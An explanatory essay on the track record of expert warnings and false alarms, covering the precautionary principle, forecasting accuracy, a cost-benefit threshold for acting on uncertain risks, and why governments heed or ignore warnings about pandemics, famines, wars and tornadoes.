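For its 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for cases in which a precaution had proved unnecessary, but received none that it considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, most of them from a handful of works that criticised health and environmental scares.

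Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (which they set at 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist. The 88 cases on their list break down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
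| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were also American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to expand corn planting because it expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest, but the disease did far less damage than the year before. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but, most scientists now think, not in people. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to let companies use radiation to kill bacteria in food, although successive reviews found irradiated food safe.

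Hansen and Tickner confirmed four of 88 alleged overreactions, or less than 5%, but that is not the share of all warnings that fail. Their list leaves out warnings that everyone accepts were correct and false alarms that no critic wrote about. They also counted a case as confirmed only if a regulator had acted, which keeps the number down. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that alarm is not counted because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Adding all eleven alarms on which no regulator acted would raise the total to 15, or 17%. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved false, it would reach 47, or 53%.

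Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published an earlier version of the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the idea was excellent but that they had labelled many risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. The criticism has some force, because the 2013 list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that most food regulators consider safe in ordinary amounts.

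The Scientific Alliance, a critic of the precautionary approach, objects in Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* that "high confidence" was the researchers' subjective judgment. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. The Alliance also points out that some parents who believed the MMR scare left their children unvaccinated, so an alarm can do harm even when no regulator acts on it.

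Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, so his study largely avoids the problem of selecting cases afterwards. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. About 280 experts took part over almost twenty years. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

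The better forecasters drew on many kinds of evidence and tended to give probabilities, while the worse ones applied one favourite idea to everything and were much more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. A forecaster's confidence is therefore a poor reason to believe their warning.

Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. When specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Expertise made little difference on borders,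 where specialists were wrong 24% of the time and non-specialists 27%.

Experts who predicted a change in one of these two fields were right about three times in four. But the samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and all the correct nuclear predictions concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. The experts were also predicting events they thought would probably happen, while many warnings concern disasters that probably won't. A minister can't use the 24% failure rate to judge those warnings.

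### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, made one of the best-known failed predictions of the twentieth century. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne and published in 1968, began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites a widely accepted count of four to five million famine deaths in that decade, most of them due to war. About a quarter of the world's people were hungry when the book appeared. Fifty years later, the share was about a tenth, although the population had more than doubled.

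Ehrlich said that critics had mistaken his scenarios for predictions. The book does describe them as possibilities, but in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. He also argued that events had proved him right. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* quotes a letter in which he estimated that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968. Even if that is correct, the deaths were spread over more than three decades, and his forecast covered only one. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, World Hunger Education Service objected in *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* that some obituaries had ignored the hundreds of millions of people affected by famine in recent decades, though far more people are affected by famines than die in them.

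Nor did Ehrlich's prediction fail because people acted on his warning. Better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation raised harvests, but new wheat varieties were already spreading in India and Pakistan before his book came out. He had also written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, so he could hardly claim that heeding him had prevented it.

The alarm about overpopulation did harm because governments and aid organisations acted on it. Ehrlich was one of many people who raised it. He supported sterilisation campaigns but did not call for the abuses that followed. Several Indian states made sterilisation a condition of getting water, electricity or ration cards, and India sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone. The people harmed by this precaution were mostly poor and had no say in it.

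The dispute over Ehrlich's record also helps explain why expert warnings have no true base rate. Two people can agree on how many people died and still disagree about whether the warning came true, because only one of them thinks the predicted deadline matters as well as the direction of events. Warnings that lead people to prevent the harm look the same as false alarms, and nobody keeps a register of all expert warnings.

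Even with a complete register, the answer would depend on which cases a researcher chose to compare. Tetlock and colleagues asked about 21 candidates in each of their two nuclear surveys, mostly countries that might plausibly seek the bomb. Over 25 years, the predicted change happened in 5 of the 42 cases, or 12%. If they had asked about all roughly 200 countries in each survey, the same five changes would have given a base rate of about 1%.

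### The action threshold

A decision-maker who cannot look up the chance of a harm can still calculate how high it needs to be. Let p be the probability of the harm and L the loss it would cause. Acting early costs C, whether or not the harm was coming, and removes a share e of the loss. The average loss from doing nothing is pL. The average loss from acting is C, plus whatever part of the harm gets through:

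C + p(1 − e)L

Acting is better when this is smaller than pL. Subtracting the harm that happens either way leaves C < peL, so a government should act when

p > C/(eL)

Suppose acting costs 1, the harm would cost 50, and acting early would prevent half of it. The threshold is 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%. If a government acts on 25 such warnings and 24 are wrong, it still breaks even, because it spends 25 and saves 25 by preventing half of the one real disaster. The next table changes one input at a time.

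| Change to the example | C | L | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Acting costs twice as much | 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 8% |
| The harm is ten times as large | 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| The harm is one-fifth as large | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Acting prevents nearly all the harm | 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 2.2% |
| Acting prevents little of the harm | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Acting prevents almost none of the harm | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 100% |

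Arguments over a warning are usually about p and L. The share e gets less attention but matters just as much. If the only available measure barely works, it may not be worth taking even when disaster is nearly certain.

Congress provided $135 million for the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme. Hansen and Tickner report that the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme's expected savings would have exceeded its cost once the chance of a pandemic passed a threshold of about 4% to 7%. Most experts on the advisory committee privately put that chance between 2% and 20%, so many of them could reasonably have favoured the programme.

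The calculation looks worse when it includes costs that officials had not foreseen. Federal, state and local agencies spent about $125 million on the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settlements and legal expenses probably added about $100 million. That brings the total to about $225 million and raises the threshold to between 6% and 12%. The programme's weakest point was delivery, because vaccination was slow and reached fewer than one American in five. If it had gone no faster in a real pandemic, it might have prevented only a tenth of the loss, and the threshold would have been at least 30%.

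The formula assumes that a harm either happens in full or not at all. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that real risk decisions are usually less clear-cut. When a warning covers several possible outcomes, each loss has to be multiplied by its own probability and the results added up. A 10% chance of losing 10 and a 2% chance of losing 200 add 1 and 4 to the average loss, so the less likely outcome deserves four times the weight, and planning only for the more likely one ignores most of the average loss.

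### The cost of delay and the value of waiting

The comparison so far has been between acting now and never acting. Governments can usually also wait for more evidence, but waiting does more harm when a threat grows quickly. If cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the evidence that arrives in the meantime is good enough. Suppose a week's delay would reveal for certain whether the threat is real. Acting now would remove a share e₀ of the loss, and acting in a week would remove a smaller share, e₁. A government that waits pays C only if the threat turns out to be real, but then suffers more of the harm. Its average loss is

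p × [C + (1 − e₁)L]

Acting immediately is better when

p/(1 − p) > C/[(e₀ − e₁)L]

The left side is the odds of the harm, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take C = 1 and L = 50 again, and suppose that immediate action would prevent 90% of the harm, leaving 5. If a week's delay makes the remaining harm five times as large, late action leaves 25 and so prevents only half. The government should then act at once if the odds are better than 1 to 20, a probability of about 4.8%. If it had to choose between acting now and never acting, the threshold would be 2.2%. Being able to learn the truth within a week therefore roughly doubles the threshold, but still leaves it low.

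The threshold is much higher for a slow threat. If a week's delay reduced the share prevented only from 90% to 88%, the threshold would be 50%. A government facing a gas that builds up over decades loses little by waiting a week, or even a year, for a decisive measurement, but these small losses add up if it keeps waiting for decades.

Waiting rarely produces decisive evidence, and when it produces no useful evidence, it only increases the harm. In March 2020, European governments needed about nine days to see the effect of their measures in the figures, and countries that tested few people learned little by waiting.

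Waiting is most useful when an action is hard to undo. In 1976 the US government could have cancelled its order for swine flu vaccine or stored the doses, but it could not reverse an injection. Useful evidence was also arriving. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, with minor symptoms. An American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease would be mild.

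Experience from the 1957 pandemic supported the officials who thought a stockpile would be too slow to use. Hansen and Tickner report that health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. Storing the vaccine would have let officials decide later whether to use it, but it would probably have prevented less of the harm if the virus had returned. Officials needed to weigh these two effects against each other.

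### "Probably not" and "no"

In April 2020 Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that the failure over COVID-19 came more from bad decisions than from bad predictions. Predicting the pandemic in February was hard, and even superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month. But many journalists and officials had concluded from "this probably won't be a disaster" that "there is no need to prepare". Alexander wrote that if the chance of a devastating pandemic was 10%, that should have been the headline.

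Alexander had noticed the same mistake in an earlier survey about cryonics, the practice of paying to have one's brain frozen in case someone can later revive it. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12% chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. Alexander thought the forum users considered a small chance worth the price, while the others took "probably won't work" as a reason not to sign up.

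Under the threshold formula, a government facing a 10% chance of disaster should be willing to spend up to 5% of the potential loss on measures that would prevent half of it. If a pandemic would do harm equal to a fifth of a country's annual income, counting deaths as well as lost output, the government could justify spending 1% of annual income on such measures. That would buy a great many tests, masks and protective suits, so the fact that a pandemic was unlikely was a bad reason for failing to order them.

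The formula gives less support to strict measures. If a national lockdown cost 4% of annual income and prevented half of the same loss, the threshold would be 40%. Alexander thought that "a 10 or 20 percent chance of averting catastrophe" would justify tough measures such as quarantine. But a 10% chance of a catastrophe gives a 10% chance of averting one only if the measures are certain to work. If they prevent half of the harm, the benefit is half as large. A single country's measures could also fail if travellers kept bringing the virus back.

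The case for masks has a similar gap. Alexander guessed that masks had an 80% chance of working, and described this as an 80% chance of stopping a deadly pandemic for the cost of "some silly cloth". But masks can reduce the spread of a virus without stopping it, and countries that relied on them alone did not contain COVID-19. Suppose that masks, if they worked, would prevent 5% of the harm from a pandemic. With an 80% chance that they worked and a 10% chance of a pandemic, their expected benefit would be 0.4% of that harm. They would probably still have been well worth wearing, because cloth is cheap and people can stop wearing it at any time.

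Alexander's argument therefore depends on having measures that impose little burden and work reasonably well, and in February 2020 governments had several. It would not justify every response to every 10% risk. UnHerd quotes similar advice from the superforecaster Tom Liptay, who suggests preparing for an outcome worse than 95% of the possibilities. That is sensible when choosing how many masks to stockpile, but a government that closed its schools whenever there was a 5% chance of disaster would close them far too often.

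### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, governments should not put off measures against a serious harm just because the evidence is uncertain. Environmental treaties and European Union law contain versions of the principle that differ in strength. The European Environment Agency's lessons from asbestos, CFCs and similar cases include avoiding "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

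The best reason to act on a warning that may be wrong is that governments left to themselves tend to act too late. The European Environment Agency argued in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, and it is clear who has to pay them, while the harm from doing nothing is usually more widely spread and comes later. The people who assess a technology's risks often have an interest in it, and they tend to treat unidentified dangers as if they were zero. Ignoring a correct warning is also a longer-lasting mistake than acting on a false one. It was obvious within a year that the swine flu programme had been unnecessary, but British factories went on using asbestos for decades after a health survey had proved that it injured workers.

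Hansen and Tickner go further and call the fear of false alarms "misplaced" because they found so few. But they also suggest that regulators have missed more real dangers by concentrating on avoiding false alarms. If so, false alarms were rare partly because of how much evidence regulators demanded before acting. If regulators required less evidence, they would catch more real dangers but also raise more false alarms, and the proportion cannot be determined from the 88 cases.

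The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, and that the precautionary principle can work as a kind of insurance. But in *The Paralyzing Principle*, he objects that there are "risks … on all sides", so anyone who tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, withdrawing the MMR vaccine as a precaution against autism would have exposed children to measles, and the swine flu vaccine, itself a precaution, caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

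The threshold formula can account for this. If D is the expected harm from the precaution, a government should act when p > (C + D)/(eL). A vaccine with rare side effects needs a somewhat higher chance of an epidemic to justify it, and forced sterilisation would have needed a much stronger case than Ehrlich had, if anything could have justified it.

Regulators sometimes find an option that reduces both risks. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about twenty years, the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen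 to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

Sunstein's objection shows that the precautionary principle cannot be a complete rule for making decisions, because the principle gives no way to choose between two risky options. The objection is much weaker against the more modest claim that governments should not demand proof before they act. That claim also follows from the fact that the threshold for acting is usually far below certainty.

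### Very small chances of enormous losses

The threshold is least useful when the possible loss is enormous, because the decision then depends almost entirely on the chance of harm, which is the number people know least about. If acting costs 1, the harm would cost a million, and acting prevents half of it, a government should act whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 500,000. No expert can reliably distinguish that chance from 1 in 50 million, which is a hundred times too small to justify acting.

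Past forecasts give little help in judging very small probabilities, because a researcher would need tens of thousands of 1-in-10,000 forecasts to check whether they were accurate. Tetlock and colleagues asked for probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and told forecasters to write zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero, and nobody can tell whether a forecaster who wrote zero meant 4% or one in a million. The team now regrets not having used a finer scale.

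Their 1997 survey also asked about nuclear war. Proliferation specialists gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war, the specialists would have scored worse with the same reasoning, so one outcome is very little evidence of which group had the better estimate. Risks that seem low also accumulate over time. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance each year, if the years are independent, amounts to a 63% chance over a century.

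A second difficulty is that anyone can describe a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. In Gardner and Tetlock's example, orbital defences against asteroids would cost a few trillion dollars, and finding and tracking most of the asteroids would cost a few hundred million. Comets and countless other dangers would remain, so a government could spend without limit on guarding against unpleasant surprises. A costly precaution may also carry its own tiny chance of catastrophe, and nobody can say which chance is larger.

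On the other hand, simple averages can understate the case for caution. A government can make up for a small lost bet on later ones, but a destroyed society gets no further chances. People insure their houses for this reason, even though the average customer pays in more than they get back. The formula cannot determine how far to lower the threshold for a loss that nobody could recover from, because that is partly a question of values.

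One practical response is to start with inexpensive ways to reduce the uncertainty, such as tracking asteroids before building defences against them. Another is to choose measures that help against several dangers at once. If five unrelated emergencies each have a 1% chance of happening, a reserve of hospital beds that would be useful in any of them has nearly a 5% chance of being needed. Gardner and Tetlock compare the earthquake that killed 181 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011 with a somewhat larger one that killed hundreds of thousands in Haiti the year before. They attribute the difference to New Zealand's stronger buildings, which engineers had designed to survive an earthquake without knowing when one would come.

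## What makes decision-makers act on a warning?

A threat can pass the action threshold without anyone acting on it. Scholars of war have looked closely at why, because governments often have some notice of a conflict but seldom do much to prevent it. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) compared the warnings that came before the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the 2003 war in Darfur, Sudan, the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, and Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014. They studied the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, as well as the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They counted journalists and charity workers as warners, along with intelligence analysts and diplomats.

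Meyer and colleagues attribute the success of some attempts at persuasion to a combination of the nature of the conflict, the political situation of the government receiving the warning, and that government's relationship with the person who gave it. The warner can influence at least the last of these. The usual explanation for inaction, a lack of political will, is hard to test because the main evidence for it is that leaders did nothing.

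Hindsight makes old warnings look more persuasive than they were. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant inside a militia. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. But the cable was mostly about hidden weapons, and Dallaire wrote that he had some doubts about the informant and could not rule out a trap. The warning seems unmistakable now because the genocide that began on 7 April killed at least half a million people.

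Violence followed in all four of the book's cases, so comparing them can help explain why some correct warnings persuaded people. But a false warning with the same qualities might have been just as persuasive.

### German experts before the invasion of Ukraine

Germany in the winter of 2021–22 comes close to a test of whether good warnings are enough to make decision-makers act. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) collected about 300 items on Russia and Ukraine published by researchers at four German institutes and by four prominent academics between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion. Michaels judged whether the warnings were timely, accurate and convincing, and interviewed six outside experts and four policymakers.

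In late November one researcher urged politicians to take a possible large-scale attack seriously. On 21 December another wrote that Russia should be able to launch a large-scale invasion in January or February. Michaels found that the great majority of the warnings met all three standards. Yet the invasion of Ukraine surprised much of the German government. The foreign intelligence service says it had warned ministers two weeks earlier, but its own head had arrived in Kyiv the evening before the invasion and reportedly had to leave on a 40-hour drive.

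Michaels judges the experts somewhat generously. On 16 December a researcher at one of the institutes called the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion very small. In late January a colleague there thought Russia would most likely limit its attack to the eastern region of Donbas. Most of the experts Michaels interviewed had thought or hoped until the end that a full invasion would be too damaging to Russia. German officials reasoned the same way, so they were not simply ignoring a unanimous forecast.

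The study also left out academics who mostly gave their views in speech, not writing. One of them, Johannes Varwick, took a more conciliatory line towards Russia and was well connected to policymakers. If ministers listened mainly to people like Varwick, they heard more reassuring advice than Michaels collected.

### Who gives the warning

A recipient who cannot check a warning has to judge its source. Michaels learned in the interviews that some German officials discounted the American and British intelligence because they did not know where it came from. The United States and Britain had also wrongly asserted in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which gave sceptics a reasonable basis for doubt.

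Surveys of the public also suggest that credibility matters. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado alerts. People who rated the alerts ten percentage points more accurate had about 15% to 18% higher odds of having taken protective action. Part of this association may exist because people who have taken shelter prefer to believe that the alert was accurate.

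Decision-makers also have reason to doubt a warning when the warner could benefit from it. Guinea's president, for example, accused MSF of spreading panic about Ebola to raise money. Warners can weaken such suspicions by publishing their evidence or by finding someone without the same interest who has reached the same conclusion.

Credible experts also need access to people with power. In the United States and Britain, outside experts more often work in government for a time or give evidence to legislators, so they learn what officials need to know. Michaels reports that officials showed little interest in discussing an invasion with the German experts. But outsiders can criticise government policy more freely than officials, so the people best placed to give an unwelcome warning may have the least access.

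A warning can reach a large organisation without reaching the people who decide. Dallaire could write directly to the UN's peacekeeping department, but the department did not show his cable to the Security Council, which had the power to change the force's mandate.

### What the warning asks for, and who pays

A warning is easier to act on if it comes with a specific measure that the recipient can carry out. PreventionWeb notes that many households lack the means to evacuate or strengthen their homes, so a more forceful flood warning would do little to help them. Governments can also lack the means to act, for example if they learn of an epidemic but have no tests.

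Still, a specific proposal is not enough. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons within 36 hours, but his superiors forbade it. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a failed raid in Somalia three months earlier, and UN officials feared another disaster. The German experts called for weapons for Ukraine, early agreement on sanctions and a halt to Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia. Germany offered helmets instead of weapons and stopped the pipeline only two days before the invasion.

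These measures had an immediate cost to Germany, while most of the harm from inaction would fall on Ukrainians. The same problem arises within a country when today's taxpayers would have to pay to protect tomorrow's. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), found that voters in US presidential elections rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although it estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. That estimate is rough, but even a much smaller return would mean that elections encourage politicians to wait.

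A rule agreed in advance can get around these obstacles. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, European aviation authorities quickly closed most of northern Europe's airspace without anyone having to persuade a minister, because the existing guidance for pilots was to avoid ash at any concentration. But the rule was too strict. The closure disrupted the travel of about 10 million passengers and cost the industry more than $1.7 billion before the authorities began to let aircraft fly through thin ash. Automatic responses save time, but they make a false alarm more expensive if nobody has set the threshold carefully.

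The Cipher Brief proposes making a named official responsible for turning warnings into action, and rehearsing the decision as emergency services rehearse a rescue. It also recommends that leaders defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning that came to nothing. These proposals rest mostly on one former intelligence officer's experience, but they require few resources and fit the other cases. Defending subordinates is probably the hardest, since a leader's opponents have a strong incentive to call the precaution a waste.

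### Competing crises and focusing events

Decision-makers deal with several problems at once, and acting on one warning can endanger something else they want. In 2003 American and British diplomats were trying to end a much longer war between Sudan's government and rebels in the south. Pressing the government over Darfur could have wrecked the talks. Germany's new coalition took office on 8 December 2021, when officials were still absorbing the sudden fall of Kabul to the Taliban that August. These distractions probably contributed to the delays, but governments always have other crises, even when they respond to a warning. Competing crises therefore explain little unless a researcher can show that they diverted attention or resources.

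A visible event can push a neglected problem to the top of the government's agenda. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed American officials and others involved in health and transport policy. He found that problems, possible solutions and political circumstances develop largely separately, and that government acts when the three come together. He called these often brief periods policy windows. A disaster can open one, but people who have already prepared a solution are much better placed to use it.

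Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Congress had argued over oil spill legislation since the 1970s, and it passed a comprehensive law in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Earthquakes tended to produce more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake specialists were better organised and had proposals ready.

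The discovery of the ozone hole had a similar effect on the negotiations over CFCs, while there was still time to prevent most of the harm. In a fast epidemic or a bank run, the event that convinces everyone may be the disaster itself. Focusing events can also mislead people. After one recruit died at Fort Dix in 1976, a swine flu pandemic seemed much more likely than most of the government's advisers privately believed it was.

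### Explaining exponential growth

Most people underestimate exponential growth, even when they know the mistake is common. When Schonger and Sele asked Swiss students to estimate such growth, between 83% and 91% thought that others would guess too low, depending on how the question described the growth. The students still guessed far too low themselves.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested whether correcting people's misperception of the growth would change their opinions. They ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants pictured the growth as close to a straight line, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the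 last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

In the second experiment, a randomly chosen group first read a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. This group made guesses closer to the real curve and supported social distancing more than people who had not read it. A difference in support at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the reminder had no effect (P = 0.019).

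In the third experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Five doublings would multiply the starting number by 32. One group made a single guess, while the other worked forward in five three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. This group also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (P = 0.024), and a statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the difference.

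The experiments provide good evidence that a small change in explanation can affect opinion. However, Lammers and colleagues do not report how much support rose, only that the rise was probably not due to chance. The participants were also members of the public who gave their opinions minutes after the explanation and did not have to order a lockdown or pay for one. For ministers with scientific advisers, the politics may be a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

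The method also makes any exponential forecast more vivid, including one that ignores what might slow the growth.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Officials often worry that people will stop listening after a few false alarms. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, a faulty warning siren gave false alarms. One resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably a mistake.

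Tornadoes provide the best data, because the US National Weather Service issues many warnings and records what follows. About three-quarters are false alarms, almost the same share as in Finley's 1884 tornado predictions, though modern warnings cover much smaller areas and shorter periods. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences between them. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between areas) in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

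This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to doing so by telephoning 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. When a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they sheltered rather than did nothing were about 39% lower.

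These results are puzzling because people's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds of those interviewed thought false alarms were very rare where they lived, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. People may have learned from experience without being able to put it into numbers, or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected both false alarms and behaviour. Only 11% of the people called took part, which is another reason for caution.

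Lim and colleagues found no such effect in their larger surveys. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted, and those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. But the ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, and roughly three in ten respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. Because so few counties had reliable warnings, the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 people after a 2023 storm in Japan, also found no significant effect, though it too relied on what people believed about past alarms.

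An experiment avoids the problem of comparing places that differ in other ways. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had British participants decide how much to pay for protection against extreme weather over ten imaginary seasons. Participants were randomly given accurate forecasts, forecasts with many false alarms, or forecasts with many misses. Those in the false-alarm group, who had false alarms in nearly half of the first nine seasons, afterwards offered less for protection when warned. People who had experienced many misses offered more, whether or not they were warned. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast.

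Repeated false alarms therefore probably weaken people's response, but usually do not eliminate it. The response depends heavily on whether people understand why the alarm was reasonable. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) discuss a June 2026 evacuation in Wellington, New Zealand. Forecasters correctly predicted huge waves, but the damage on shore was limited and critics called the warning an overreaction. Eaves and colleagues recommend publishing a review after each alarm to explain what officials knew and why they acted. They suspect that distrust of institutions is a bigger problem than warning fatigue, citing a mayor who refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone in April and suggested that such declarations were becoming "woke".

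These results do not transfer easily to warnings about whole societies. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes and costs almost nothing, while closing schools or restricting banks is expensive. A household in Oklahoma may receive several tornado warnings a year from the same agency and get a sense of how often it is right, but a minister may face one serious pandemic warning in a career, from specialists who have never warned that government before. One expensive false alarm could therefore damage trust more than dozens of tornado warnings, though these studies cannot show whether it does. The best lesson to carry over is to state a probability, because this prepares people for the possibility that nothing will happen.

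### Predictable surprises and lone experts

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, then both at Harvard Business School, argued in *Predictable Surprises* (2004) that many disasters surprise leaders who already had the information they needed to foresee them. In such cases, leaders know about a problem that is getting worse. Fixing it would cost money now for a benefit that comes later and may never be visible. A small group that profits from the delay also resists change.

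Bazerman and Watkins's main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. US government auditors had reported weaknesses in airport security for years, while airlines opposed measures that would cost money and delay passengers. Bazerman and Watkins blame wishful thinking, organisations that do not share information, and lobbying. They advise leaders to look for such threats systematically, rank them by likely damage, and build support for action before a crisis.

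These habits are sensible, but the list of features cannot identify which warnings will come true. Bazerman and Watkins began with disasters and looked back for the signs. Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass famine in the 1970s had most of these features too. Leaders knew that the population was growing, the problem seemed to be getting worse, and prevention would have been expensive at first. Someone using the list in 1968 might have ranked famine near the top.

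The "Cassandra coefficient" in Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings* (2017) has the same weakness, because they also started from disasters that had happened. Its factors cover the warning, the person who gives it, the decision-makers and the critics. Clarke and Eddy look for a recognised expert who reasons from data, and for critics who reject the conclusion without answering the evidence. This is a much better way to judge a warning than by the fame or manner of the person who gives it.

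The Madoff case suggests that testing a warning's claims is more reliable than judging the person who makes them. From 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos told US regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. He calculated that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more options of a certain kind than existed on the exchange. Regulators could have tested this claim without deciding whether Markopolos himself was credible, but the fraud lasted until Madoff confessed in December 2008. Few warnings about the future allow such a decisive check, though many contain some claim that an independent specialist can test with little effort.

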